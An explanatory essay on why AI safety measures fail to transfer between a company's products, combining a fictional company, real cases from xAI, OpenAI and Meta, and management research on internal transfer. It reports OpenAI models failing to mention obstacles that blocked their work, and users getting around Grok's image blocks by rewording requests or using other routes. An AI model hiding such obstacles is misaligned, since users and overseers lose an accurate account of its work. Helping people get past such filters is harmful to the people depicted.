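# Why safety practices fail to spread across product lines within AI companies

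## What it means for a safeguard to stop at one product

AI companies commonly sell several products that run on one underlying model. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from those products, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, a filter, an age check, monitoring, or a review before release. Some safeguards reach every product a company sells with no extra work, while others protect only the users of one product. Management researchers have asked since at least the 1990s why a good practice in one part of a firm fails to reach another. There is little direct research on this question for AI safeguards, so any explanation of why they fail to spread across a company's products relies partly on findings from other industries.

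Larkfield, a company invented for this example, has one large model and four products. The chat app is for the general public. The coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The image tool generates and alters pictures. Developer access, usually called an API (application programming interface), lets other businesses send requests to the model and build their own products on the answers. These are sibling products, which means they share a model but each has its own team. Suppose the chat team has worked out how to handle users who may harm themselves. It is then the source team, and the other three are possible receiving teams. How much work a receiving team faces depends on where in the system the chat team put its safeguard.

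### Where a safeguard can sit

Developers train a model-level safeguard into the model, so it is present to some degree wherever the model runs. They build a product-level safeguard around the model in one product, and must add it separately to every other product. Many safeguards fall somewhere between the two.

A safeguard requires the least work from other product teams when it is trained into the model. In 2026, OpenAI moved one safeguard from prompting to training. It had deployed earlier models with extra prompting to stop them from accidentally overwriting a user's files. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that family of models, the company trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this even without the extra prompting. A product team that had never heard of the prompt would now get the protection anyway, though how much depends on the model. On OpenAI's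 test of avoidance alone, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor GPT-5.5. The small model Luna scored 0.73, so a product that runs on Luna gets less protection than one that runs on Sol.

A trained safeguard can also depend on information from outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new safety training for users under 18, which takes effect when OpenAI knows or predicts that the user is a minor. Every product that uses such a model gets the trained behaviour, but the user's age has to be supplied separately. If Larkfield trained its model the same way and its coding agent never passed on an age, a fifteen-year-old using the agent would get the adult behaviour. This is an inference from the design, and OpenAI has not reported such a failure.

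A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation, is easy to change but affects only the products that include it. Anthropic's Claude apps use one that encourages, among other things, factual and objective discussion. *System prompts*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, notes that updates to this prompt do not apply to the Claude API, so a business that builds on the API has to write its own instructions. OpenAI, by contrast, puts its confirmation policy, the rules on when an agent must ask the user before acting, in the system message in both ChatGPT and the API, and API developers can customise it. The ability to follow such a policy is trained into the model, but OpenAI leaves the specific rules in the prompt, partly so that it can change them quickly when a problem turns up.

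Filters check what a user sends or what the model produces, and block some of it. If Larkfield runs its filter on the servers that handle traffic from all four products, every team gets it without extra work. If the chat team built the filter into the chat app, the other teams must install it themselves. Some filters are also tied to a particular model. One of OpenAI's newer filters, the activation classifier, looks for patterns in the model's internal activity while it composes an answer. Those patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI trains and tunes the classifier separately for each one. Such a filter can cover every product on one model and still miss a product that runs on another. At the GPT-5.6 launch, OpenAI had activation classifiers for Sol and Terra but not for Luna.

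Outside developers mostly have to assemble their own filters. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers them written policies that work with a free classifier. Its rationale is that each application has its own risks, which its developers understand best.

Account features depend on the company knowing something about the person who has logged in. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as conversation topics, the times of day the person uses ChatGPT and the account's age. The system then switches on teen protections. Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that it had started on ChatGPT's consumer plans. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen version of the app adds break reminders and lets parents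 set quiet hours. OpenAI calls age prediction and parental controls "product-level safeguards".

At Larkfield, the coding agent could easily read the chat app's age estimate if both products used the same login. The API could not, because its customers are businesses, and a teenager who uses one of those businesses' homework apps has no Larkfield account. OpenAI lets API customers attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, so it can act against one abusive person without cutting off the whole business. But the identifier is optional and does not establish anyone's age.

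A safeguard that a company has deliberately extended to several products may still be much weaker in one than in another. Monitoring, for example, means checking whole conversations for trouble, often with people reviewing what the software flags. It depends on records, and products keep different ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors for signs that an agent is acting outside the user's instructions in ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex and in one of its developer interfaces, the Responses API. Some requests through that API carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor still checks them, but it cannot join them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI's thresholds for acting against an account also vary by product.

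The last safeguard is the release process, meaning the tests and approvals before a launch. Some checks apply to the model, so every product built on it benefits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, for example, mentions an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before OpenAI's own staff could use it. Other checks apply to a single product, and a new product on an existing model gets them only if somebody decides that it needs them. OpenAI ran such checks on dots, a line of always-on agents that it launched on Astra 26 days after the model itself. It sent the agents 50,000 simulated emails, 16,600 of them attacks, and recorded no successful attacks. Human testers found weaknesses in how dots asked users for confirmation, and OpenAI then revised the confirmation policy and retested. It also extended its monitoring to dots and compared how often its filters blocked high-risk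 cyber activity there and in Codex (87.5 per cent in dots, 85 per cent in Codex). This is OpenAI's own account of a transfer that went well, but it still shows how much work a new product can require even when the model has not changed.

### A coverage table for Larkfield

A coverage table lists products and safeguards, and marks whether each safeguard is present, absent or deliberately omitted in each product. Larkfield's table might look like this for its measures against self-harm and the more general protections around them.

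| Safeguard | Where it sits | Chat app | Coding agent | Image tool | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of requests for self-harm methods | Model training | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Instruction to offer a crisis line | System prompt | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Self-harm filter for text | Shared servers | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Age check | User account | Present | Absent | Absent | Omitted: end users have no Larkfield account |
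| Human review of flagged sessions | Monitoring | Present | Present | Absent | Omitted: contracts forbid storing the data |
| Outside testing before launch | Release process | Present | Present | Absent | Present |

Larkfield's image tool has only one of the six safeguards, and that one came with the model. Someone who reads only the top row will miss this and conclude that Larkfield has dealt with self-harm in every product. It is also uncertain whether the one safeguard works in the image tool. If Larkfield's engineers tested refusals only in written conversation, nobody yet knows how the model responds when the same request arrives as a description of a picture. "Present" in the training row should mean that a team has tested the behaviour in that product, but it may mean only that the product uses the model.

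The eight cells marked "absent" should not all be counted as failures. A coding agent, for example, may have little use for a crisis line, though people do type personal things into whatever product they have open. The two cells marked "omitted" differ because somebody at Larkfield considered the safeguard and wrote down a reason for leaving it out. An outsider testing the products could not tell an absent safeguard from an omitted one.

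Companies publish partial tables of this kind. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists protections in rows, with columns for adults and teens, so a parent can see what changes for a minor. It doesn't have a separate column for each product.

### What a transfer involves

The standard description of how a practice moves inside a firm comes from Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), a study of 122 transfers at eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. "Internal stickiness" is his term for the difficulty of transferring a practice between units of one firm. He defines a transfer as the firm's exact or partial replication of a practice that one part of the organisation performs in a superior way and that is better than the internal alternatives and any known outside ones. Szulanski preferred "transfer" to "diffusion" because each movement is a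 distinct event between a particular source and recipient, and because it matters who the recipient is.

Two parts of the definition need care when the practice is a safeguard. First, for Szulanski, a practice is the routine use of knowledge, some of which exists only in people's skills and in how they work together. Larkfield's image team could copy the code of the chat team's filter in an afternoon, but the practice also includes the people who read the borderline cases and the judgement they use to move the threshold. Second, the definition describes the practice as "superior". Szulanski's companies picked practices that they already believed worth copying, whereas people often disagree about whether a chat safeguard is the better practice for a coding agent.

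Szulanski divides a transfer into four stages, and a safeguard can fail at any of them:

- Initiation covers everything up to the decision to transfer. The need and the knowledge to meet it may both exist in the firm without anyone connecting them, as when Larkfield's image team never learns that the chat team has a filter.
- Implementation runs from that decision to the first day of use, while the two teams exchange resources and often adapt the practice. Larkfield's engineers might copy the filter and leave behind the list of slang terms that the chat team's reviewers update every week.
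- Ramp-up lasts from the first day of use until results are satisfactory. The filter might block medical illustrators, who complain, and the image team might then loosen it until it catches almost nothing.
- Integration is the period in which satisfactory use turns into routine. The employee who reviewed flagged pictures could change jobs, with nobody taking over the queue.

A summary by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, describes the difficulty of initiation as recognising an opportunity and then acting on it. If no one thinks to transfer a safeguard such as a filter, nobody would notice the omission until a user comes to harm, whereas a filter that goes wrong in ramp-up draws complaints.

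### Five histories behind one gap

Suppose Larkfield's image tool gives a user a picture that encourages self-harm, and a reporter establishes that the chat app would have blocked the same content as text. This difference could have arisen in at least five ways.

The image team may never have noticed that it needed the safeguard. Its members worried about copyright and faked photographs of politicians, and self-harm did not come up. Nobody decided whether to adopt the safeguard, so a search of Larkfield's files would find no record of a decision.

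The team may instead have known about the filter and declined it, perhaps to keep a launch date. An open refusal leaves a record, but many refusals are less open, such as keeping a task "planned for next quarter" for four quarters in a row. Szulanski lists foot-dragging and passivity, along with outright rejection, as ways reluctant recipients respond.

A third possibility is that the team adopted the filter only on paper. Organisation scholars use "decoupling" to mean having a policy without changing daily practice, and Szulanski calls one form of it "feigned acceptance". The image team reports that the filter is on, and it does run, but it only records harmful pictures and doesn't block them. A coverage table based on teams' reports would list the filter as "present". Someone would have to check the logs or test the filter with harmful requests to find the problem.

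The filter may also have worked and then lapsed. This could happen if it relied on the image model's internal activity and Larkfield replaced the model over the summer. OpenAI tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, which suggests that a filter of this type would need to be retuned whenever the model changed. People can also cause a lapse. Szulanski notes that early difficulties may become an excuse for dropping a new practice and going back to the old one.

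Finally, the company may have left the safeguard out for a good reason. In one real case, OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in an interface called Chat Completions because, it says, the interface does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. An outsider can examine a reason that specific, and it would no longer apply if OpenAI changed the interface. Larkfield's reason for having no age check on its API is of the same kind. It is hard to think of such a reason for the image tool, and an explanation Larkfield wrote after the reporter called would deserve less trust than one it had written earlier.

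The remedy depends on why a product team lacks the safeguard. Telling the team that the safeguard exists would help if it had overlooked the need, but not if it had already decided against adopting it. If management ordered a team that had refused to adopt the safeguard, the team might comply only on paper.

There are four competing explanations for gaps like Larkfield's. The receiving team may lack the knowledge to recognise, install or run the safeguard. Szulanski's survey of companies outside the AI industry found that this kind of obstacle mattered more than weak motivation. The team may also have too little reason to adopt the safeguard, because it takes up the team's time or loses it users while others get most of the benefit. There may be an ownership gap, in which each product has a responsible team but nobody has the job of carrying a safeguard from one product to another. Or the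 safeguard may not suit the second product, so leaving it out or building something different was the right decision.

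## Cases at AI companies

The best evidence for or against these four explanations would be an AI company's internal records, such as meeting minutes, emails, and tickets that were closed without the work being done. Almost none of these records are public. Outsiders can still compare a company's products, and for a few safeguards they have established which product had the safeguard on which date.

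### Grok's image editing, January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People can use it through a stand-alone app, on Grok.com, or inside X, the social network Musk also owns. On X, its account, @grok, replies publicly to anyone who tags it. According to *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a test report by Common Sense Media, an American group that rates technology for families, users may have started misusing the account in June or July 2025. They tagged @grok under a photograph of a real person, typed something like "put her in a bikini", and got back an edited picture that everyone on X could see. The practice became a craze in December.

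The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images that @grok posted over 24 hours. Oh found that sexualised content made up 85 per cent of the account's output, with roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to Nolan (2026) in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*. The five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, analysed over 20,000 Grok images and found people in "minimal attire" in more than half. About 2 per cent of those people appeared to be minors, according to Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

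On Friday 9 January, xAI set a first limit on Grok's image features. The Grok account announced that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", and Nolan reported that the vast majority of users had lost the feature. But Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted the same day that the stand-alone app still made pictures for people without a subscription. TechSpot (2026) later reported that the limit stopped free users only when they asked @grok in a public reply, and that they could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in X's phone app.

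The limit was a weak safeguard even in the public replies. Charging for a tool reduces the number of people who can use it but doesn't change what it will produce. The argument for the limit was that subscribers with a credit card on file are easier to identify. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that the change put no "meaningful limitations" on the model. Ashley St. Clair, whose photographs users had altered, said many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified users.

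On Wednesday 14 January, X's safety team announced that it had taken technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. Only subscribers could now create or edit images through that account. X also promised a geographic block to stop users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" wherever such pictures are illegal. These measures all concerned Grok on X, and Matthews (2026) pointed out that X did not mention any safety measures for the separate Grok site.

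Reporters and researchers started testing at once. Matthews's newspaper, the Washington Times, found on the afternoon of 15 January that free users could still alter pictures on X with the edit button on an opened image. In Britain, where the geographic block applied, Grok now refused some requests. But TechSpot cited tests by The Verge, whose staff there could still undress pictures of real women with free accounts, often just by rewording the request. Common Sense Media also found it relatively easy on 15 January to get revealing deepfakes from a free account. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, quoted by Matthews, gave the clearest comparison between products when he said of Grok.com: "We can generate nudity in ways that Grok on X cannot."

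| Route to Grok's images | After the limit of 9 January | After the announcement of 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies by @grok | Subscribers only | Subscribers only, with a ban on putting real people in revealing clothing |
| Editing tool on X's site and in X's app | Still open to free users | Geographic block where such images are illegal; free users could still edit on 15 January |
| Stand-alone Grok app | Still free | Not mentioned by X |
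| Grok.com | No limit reported | Not mentioned by X; AI Forensics could still produce nudity |

The British and Grok.com results are different kinds of failure. X had installed a block in Britain, and people got around it. On Grok.com, Bouchaud could get a bikini image just by uploading a picture and asking for one, so the site either had no such block or had one that did not work at all.

Neither X nor xAI gave a reason in January for starting with the reply account. A representative of X told Nolan that the company was "looking into" the new restrictions, and xAI replied with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and said that anyone who made illegal content with it would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. According to Common Sense Media, X and xAI blamed the deepfakes on user requests and "adversarial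 hacking".

There is documentation of where the safeguard applied, but not of what caused the gap. One guess is that @grok came first because its output was public. Journalists and regulators could see every picture it made, while a picture made in the stand-alone app stayed private until the user shared it. Another guess is that X's safety team, which made the announcement, had no authority over Grok.com. Both guesses fit the dates equally well.

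Regulators might eventually settle the matter, because they can demand internal records. On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve all its internal documents about Grok. Ofcom, the British media regulator, called the change of 14 January a "welcome development" but kept its formal investigation open. California's attorney general had also opened an investigation, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok outright. None of the investigations had produced a finding at that point.

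### Three ways into Grok for a teenager

Common Sense Media tested Grok for much more than deepfakes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its testers used the iPhone app, the website and the @grok account, on free and paid plans, with test accounts for users aged 13 to 17. In the app, they gave a true age on some accounts and a false one on others.

xAI's app asks new users their age, but its website doesn't. A teenager who answers truthfully in the app gets the default chat, two voice modes for children and one companion character, a red panda called Good Rudi, plus image generation on a paid plan. A fifteen-year-old on the website can use the adult companions, some of which xAI designed for erotic role-play, and settings such as "Conspiracy Mode". xAI's terms of service require users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission until they are 18, but the testers found no real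 means of enforcing this.

This is the clearest example in the Grok record of a safeguard that exists in one product but is missing from a related one. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap, since adding an age question to a web page is easy for an AI company. xAI may have left the question out to keep sign-up short, or nobody may have thought about it.

However, copying the app's safeguards to the website might not have protected its users much, because they barely worked in the app. Users could remove the app's restrictions by entering a false date of birth. Common Sense Media still obtained sexualised images with Kids Mode switched on, and in long conversations Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit content.

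The @grok account was also more tolerant of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories than the app, and less definite than the app and the website about which conspiracy theories are hoaxes. It gave specific guidance on violence to a test account set to age 14. Because the testers compared only answers, their results can't establish whether xAI deliberately wrote looser instructions for @grok or wrote stricter ones for the app and never carried them over.

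### GPT-6.2 and the obstacles it left out

OpenAI itself reported the next case, which is much less dramatic. On 17 November 2026 the company released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They arrived simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, the coding agent Codex and the API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who asks for a summary of five contracts, one of which isn't in the folder, would then get a summary of four and no warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception". In a review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the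 card's overview, where OpenAI lists the omission of known obstacles among the main safety results.

OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. These instructions are a product-level safeguard against a fault in a model that three products share.

There is no public sign that ChatGPT Work or the API received the same instructions. ChatGPT probably did not, though OpenAI could have changed its prompt without announcing it. For the API, the nearest equivalent is advice. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that OpenAI had issued a guide to the new model, and Sina's *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026), a Chinese article on the guidance, translates eight prompts that OpenAI recommends. Developers can put these prompts in a message at the start of their requests, ChatGPT users can paste them into their personal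 settings, and Codex users can paste them into a file that Codex reads when it starts.

None of the eight is a plain order to list what went wrong, though some come close. Under one, the model should tell the user which assumptions and decisions it made, and stop and ask when it meets an obstacle it can't get past. Under another, it should check every requirement before declaring a task finished, which Sina presents as a cure for a model that can't finish a job and doesn't tell the user. A model could follow all eight, work around the missing contract and still not mention it in the final report.

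The prompts also have no effect until a developer installs them, so a developer who never reads the guide gets the model with its fault. Old instructions may make the fault worse. Southern reported that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting old instructions to "be concise". An API customer who leaves such an instruction in place is telling an already concise model to write even less, and it may leave out an awkward detail, such as a missing file. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

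OpenAI has not said publicly why the fix went into Codex. It probably knew the difference between the two kinds of safeguard, because its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), on an earlier coding model, listed model-level and product-level measures separately. Habit may have played a part. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reports that Codex's standing instructions for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had posted on GitHub, forbade the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons and pigeons. The ban seems to have been meant to correct an earlier tendency to bring up such creatures. Changing a prompt is a fast way to correct a model's unwanted behavior in the product where it annoys people most.

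It may also be temporary. API customers depend on the advice for now, but if OpenAI trains the fix into a later model, as it did with the precaution against overwriting files, they will get the protection without any transfer between product teams.

### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

A safeguard can also spread quickly. OpenAI launched parental controls in ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. A day later it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short videos, with parental controls included. A parent who had linked a teenager's account in ChatGPT could use ChatGPT to turn off Sora's personalised feed, control direct messages and restrict endless scrolling.

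The one-day interval somewhat understates how long the spread took, because the teams must have prepared both launches well in advance. It is still the fastest spread among these cases, probably because the two products share accounts. Sora's team could use the existing link between a parent's account and a teenager's, but it had to build its own list of settings because a video feed raises problems that a chat window doesn't. OpenAI has not published how the two teams divided the work, so this explanation is inferred from the design of the products.

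Age prediction took longer to reach even its first product. OpenAI announced the plan in September 2025 and began the rollout on ChatGPT's consumer plans four months later, in January 2026. OpenAI introduced it as a ChatGPT feature, so an outsider can't assume that Sora ever used it.

Neither safeguard covers teenagers who use another company's app built on OpenAI's API. OpenAI leaves their protection to the app's developers and provides written policies to help, reasoning that developers know their own risks best. Unusually among these cases, the company explained the omission. Its explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many developers adopted the policies, and a teenager using a homework app can't find out whether its developer did.

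With ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, the problem was instead that some safeguards did not work as promised. Common Sense Media tested the product and published the results on 7 October. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that some features worked as intended, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. However, the alerts meant to tell parents when a child is at risk of suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder failed, and so did the support for teenagers in crisis. The chatbot also still talked "like a friend", although OpenAI had promised that it would not suggest it had personal feelings toward the user. Chatterjee (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, wrote that most of the safeguards failed.

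If the testers are right, a parent whose child uses ChatGPT for Teens and a parent whose child uses another developer's API-based app may both get no alert when it matters. A coverage table would still show the alert as present in ChatGPT and absent in the other app. OpenAI would have to repair ChatGPT's alert, whereas somebody would have to build one for the other app. Copying ChatGPT's alert to more products before repairing it would make the table look better but would not help parents.

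OpenAI disputes the results. It said that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", which would make the findings inaccurate. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it evaluates. An outsider can't settle the dispute without knowing when the controls became active on the test accounts. But OpenAI's objection implies that the controls don't work for some time after a parent starts to set them up. A coverage table that lists controls only as "present" or "absent" can't show this period, and a parent could easily think the controls were already working.

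### Meta's limits on teenagers' AI chats

Meta puts its chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and a separate Meta AI app. They include a general assistant and many "AI characters", which have personalities and often play a role. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set rules for what the chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The same bad rule applied on all three, permitting romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

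Meta used a common rule for its chatbots, so the same mistake affected every app, rather than one product lacking a safeguard that another had. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid romantic conversations with them. A correction made in training can reach as many apps as the mistake did, provided the chatbot can identify which users are teenagers.

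Meta planned to introduce parental controls for AI characters one product at a time. In October 2025 it announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with the characters, starting on Instagram in four English-speaking countries in early 2026. In January 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta said that within weeks it would remove teenagers' access to AI characters in all its apps until it had a new version. Teenagers would keep access to its general assistant.

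After about fourteen weeks, Meta replaced the parental control it had planned for Instagram with a blunter measure, switching the feature off in every app. Meta did not explain the change in terms of transfer between products, but the second measure is easier to apply across them. A parental control needs a settings page and a link between two accounts in each app. Switching a feature off takes much less work and doesn't have to be adapted to each product.

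The pause still depends on knowing a user's age. Meta said it would apply to people who had given a teenager's date of birth and to self-declared adults whom its age-prediction software flagged as possibly younger. Its apps don't all hold the same information. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which have stricter settings, in September 2024, and Meta extended them to Facebook and Messenger in April 2025. Neither launch included WhatsApp, where accounts are based on a phone number. The pause may therefore have missed more teenagers on WhatsApp than on Instagram. This is an inference from how the accounts work, as Meta's announcement did not address each app separately.

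### How far these cases can be trusted

News reports are a poor sample for judging how often safeguards spread, because failures draw more coverage than successes. Grok's failure became a scandal because @grok published its pictures, which let Oh count them by the hour. Nobody outside xAI could make a similar count for the stand-alone app, so the best-known figure covers only @grok, the first product to be limited. Sora's parental controls drew little attention because people expect a new app to have such settings.

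A second bias comes from what companies choose to publish. The gap between Codex and the API is known because OpenAI tested for the fault, reported it and explained where it had put the fix. A company that kept quiet about the same problem would look better in a list of cases. Google and Anthropic hardly appear in this list, but that is little evidence of how well safeguards spread between their products.

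The public evidence rarely shows why companies made these decisions. Apart from Meta's standards, which became public only through a journalist, and Codex's instructions, which OpenAI posted, the evidence consists of company announcements and outside tests. A tester can establish that Grok's website doesn't ask for an age but not why it doesn't, and the four explanations differ on the reason. Only OpenAI's treatment of API developers comes with a stated reason, and that reason comes from OpenAI itself.

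## First explanation: the receiving team lacks the knowledge

A product team can want a safeguard and have the time to install it, but still fail because it doesn't know enough. Its members may not recognise the danger, be able to tell a good filter from a bad one, or know how to adjust a good filter once it's installed. On this view, Larkfield's image team has no self-harm filter because nobody on the team has worked on self-harm, so nobody knew what to ask the chat team for.

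Ignorance can also look like unwillingness. Engineers who don't understand a filter have some reason to distrust it, delay adopting it and switch it off at the first complaint. A manager who sees this will probably conclude that the team doesn't care, and will offer a bonus or issue an order. Neither will help much if the real obstacle is a lack of knowledge.

Expertise seems scarce in the AI industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, more than 120 of which found that even people whose job is responsible AI often lack expertise in it. This shortage may or may not be what stops a safeguard from moving between products. The argument that it does stop them comes mostly from management research on other industries.

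### Why a team needs to know something already

In *Absorptive Capacity*, a widely cited account of this problem, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

Their argument starts with individual memory. People store new knowledge by linking it to concepts they already have, so someone with few relevant concepts has little to link it to. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant. Gaining this advantage takes a good deal of practice on related problems, not just a brief introduction.

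After a presentation on the chat team's filter, a Larkfield engineer who once spent a year adjusting a spam filter would ask how often it blocks harmless messages. An engineer who has never run a filter couldn't judge from the same presentation whether it is any good, and might ask only whether it is easy to install.

Absorptive capacity also builds on itself. What a firm learns this year makes next year's learning easier and helps the firm judge which new developments matter. A firm that knows little about a field therefore sees little reason to learn more. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, however valuable the new knowledge becomes.

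Cohen and Levinthal suggest that the "not-invented-here" syndrome, the habit of rejecting ideas from elsewhere, may sometimes arise because an idea is too far from what the firm knows for anyone there to appreciate it. Managers tend to blame pride instead. Each earlier decision not to invest in the relevant knowledge may have been reasonable, and the result looks foolish only in retrospect. Cohen and Levinthal also expect firms with little capacity to absorb outside knowledge to look for new methods mainly after a failure, such as a fall in profits. If product teams behave the same way, a team that knows little about safety will look for a safety filter mainly after a scandal.

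A firm can partly make up for missing knowledge with people who link its units, whom Cohen and Levinthal call gatekeepers or boundary-spanners. A gatekeeper follows what others are doing and translates it into terms that colleagues can use. Larkfield might ask one of its safety engineers to sit in on the coding agent team's weekly meetings and explain what the chat team has learned. Gatekeepers also usually know whom to ask, which is valuable in itself.

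But a gatekeeper can't do all the learning for a group. Colleagues need enough background to follow the gatekeeper's translation, and they need more when teams are more specialised. A single central gatekeeper may also work badly when technology changes quickly and nobody can predict which unit will need which knowledge. In those conditions, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing many people to outside ideas. AI companies seem to face these conditions, although the recommendation predates them by decades.

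Cohen and Levinthal wrote mainly about firms learning from outside sources, so applying their theory to sibling products extends it somewhat. They used statistics to study how much companies in different industries spend on research and development, not whether one team can adopt another team's practice.

### Szulanski's survey

Szulanski tested absorptive capacity inside firms, alongside eight other possible barriers to transfer. The eight participating companies picked transfers of practices that needed the coordinated effort of many people, such as software development procedures. For each transfer, Szulanski sent one questionnaire each to the source unit, the recipient and a third party. He got back 271, a response rate of 61 per cent, covering 122 transfers of 38 practices. Kaiser Permanente was the only healthcare organisation, and the other seven participants were mostly oil and technology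 companies.

To measure stickiness, he assumed that easy transfers are uneventful and that people remember the ones that produced problems they couldn't handle by routine. He gave each transfer five scores. One measured the outcome by whether the transfer missed its milestones or went over budget and whether the recipient was satisfied. The other four measured difficulties at each stage of the transfer, from initiation to integration. For the ramp-up stage, for example, respondents said whether trained people had left the recipient unit, forcing it to hire replacements in a hurry.

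He then used canonical correlation, a statistical method for comparing two groups of measurements. It combines the nine barriers into one weighted sum and the five stickiness scores into another, using the weights that make the two sums correlate most strongly. These are the weights for the barriers.

| Barrier | Weight | Example of what respondents judged |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | 0.53 | Whether the recipient had the skills to implement the practice |
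| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 | Whether people knew why a given action led to a given result |
| Arduous relationship | 0.33 | How easily source and recipient communicated |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 | Whether the recipient saw any benefit in planning the transfer |
| Barren organisational context | 0.10 | Whether staff could easily justify time spent visiting other units |
| Unproven practice | 0.09 | Whether there was solid proof that the practice helped |
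| Source seems unreliable | 0.09 | Whether the source had a hidden agenda |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 | Whether the source saw any benefit in training the recipient's staff |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | −0.25 | Whether the recipient periodically retrained its staff |

The first weight is 0.53 in Szulanski's figure and 0.54 in his text, a difference that doesn't matter.

If two transfers are alike except that one recipient's absorptive capacity is worse by one standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average), the weight of 0.54 means that this recipient's transfer has a barrier sum 0.54 higher. It doesn't mean that ignorance causes 54 per cent of failed transfers. The barrier sum and the stickiness sum had a correlation of 0.87, so the transfer's predicted stickiness is 0.87 × 0.54, or about 0.47 standard deviations, higher. The same calculation for the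 recipient's lack of motivation gives 0.87 × 0.18, or about 0.16. In this sample, a difference in absorptive capacity was therefore associated with about three times as much extra stickiness as an equally large difference in motivation.

Szulanski classed the top three barriers as knowledge problems. He included an arduous relationship because the recipient gets its knowledge through that relationship. The result contradicted the usual view among managers, who blamed turf protection, resistance to change and a lack of incentives. It also contradicted the strategy scholar Michael Porter, who had written that business units would rarely cooperate unless the company rewarded them for it.

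The negative weight was surprising because it meant that recipients that were bad at keeping up new routines had slightly easier transfers. Szulanski attributes this to the survey's timing, within months of each transfer, when recipients with good habits were still used to the old practice and had to unlearn it first. For the same reason, a coding team with its own well-run review process might have more trouble adopting the chat team's process than a team that has none.

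### How much the survey can support

Szulanski's main analysis used 87 of the 271 questionnaires, because many respondents had left questions about the outcome blank. When he dropped the outcome score and reran the analysis with 142 questionnaires, the top three barriers kept their order but some of the others changed places. He concluded that the sample may be too small to trust any weight outside the top three. Both weights for motivation fall outside it, so the survey supports "knowledge mattered more" much better than any particular figure for how little motivation mattered. The questionnaires also provide less evidence than the same number of separate transfers would, since up to three people described the same transfer.

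A more serious problem for the question of safeguards is that Szulanski could study only transfers that had reached the point of use, which respondents reported on four to eight months later. He acknowledged that aborted transfers "remained elusive". The survey therefore omits teams that never heard of a practice and teams that refused it outright. These are two of the five possible histories behind Larkfield's gap, and motivation should matter most in cases of refusal.

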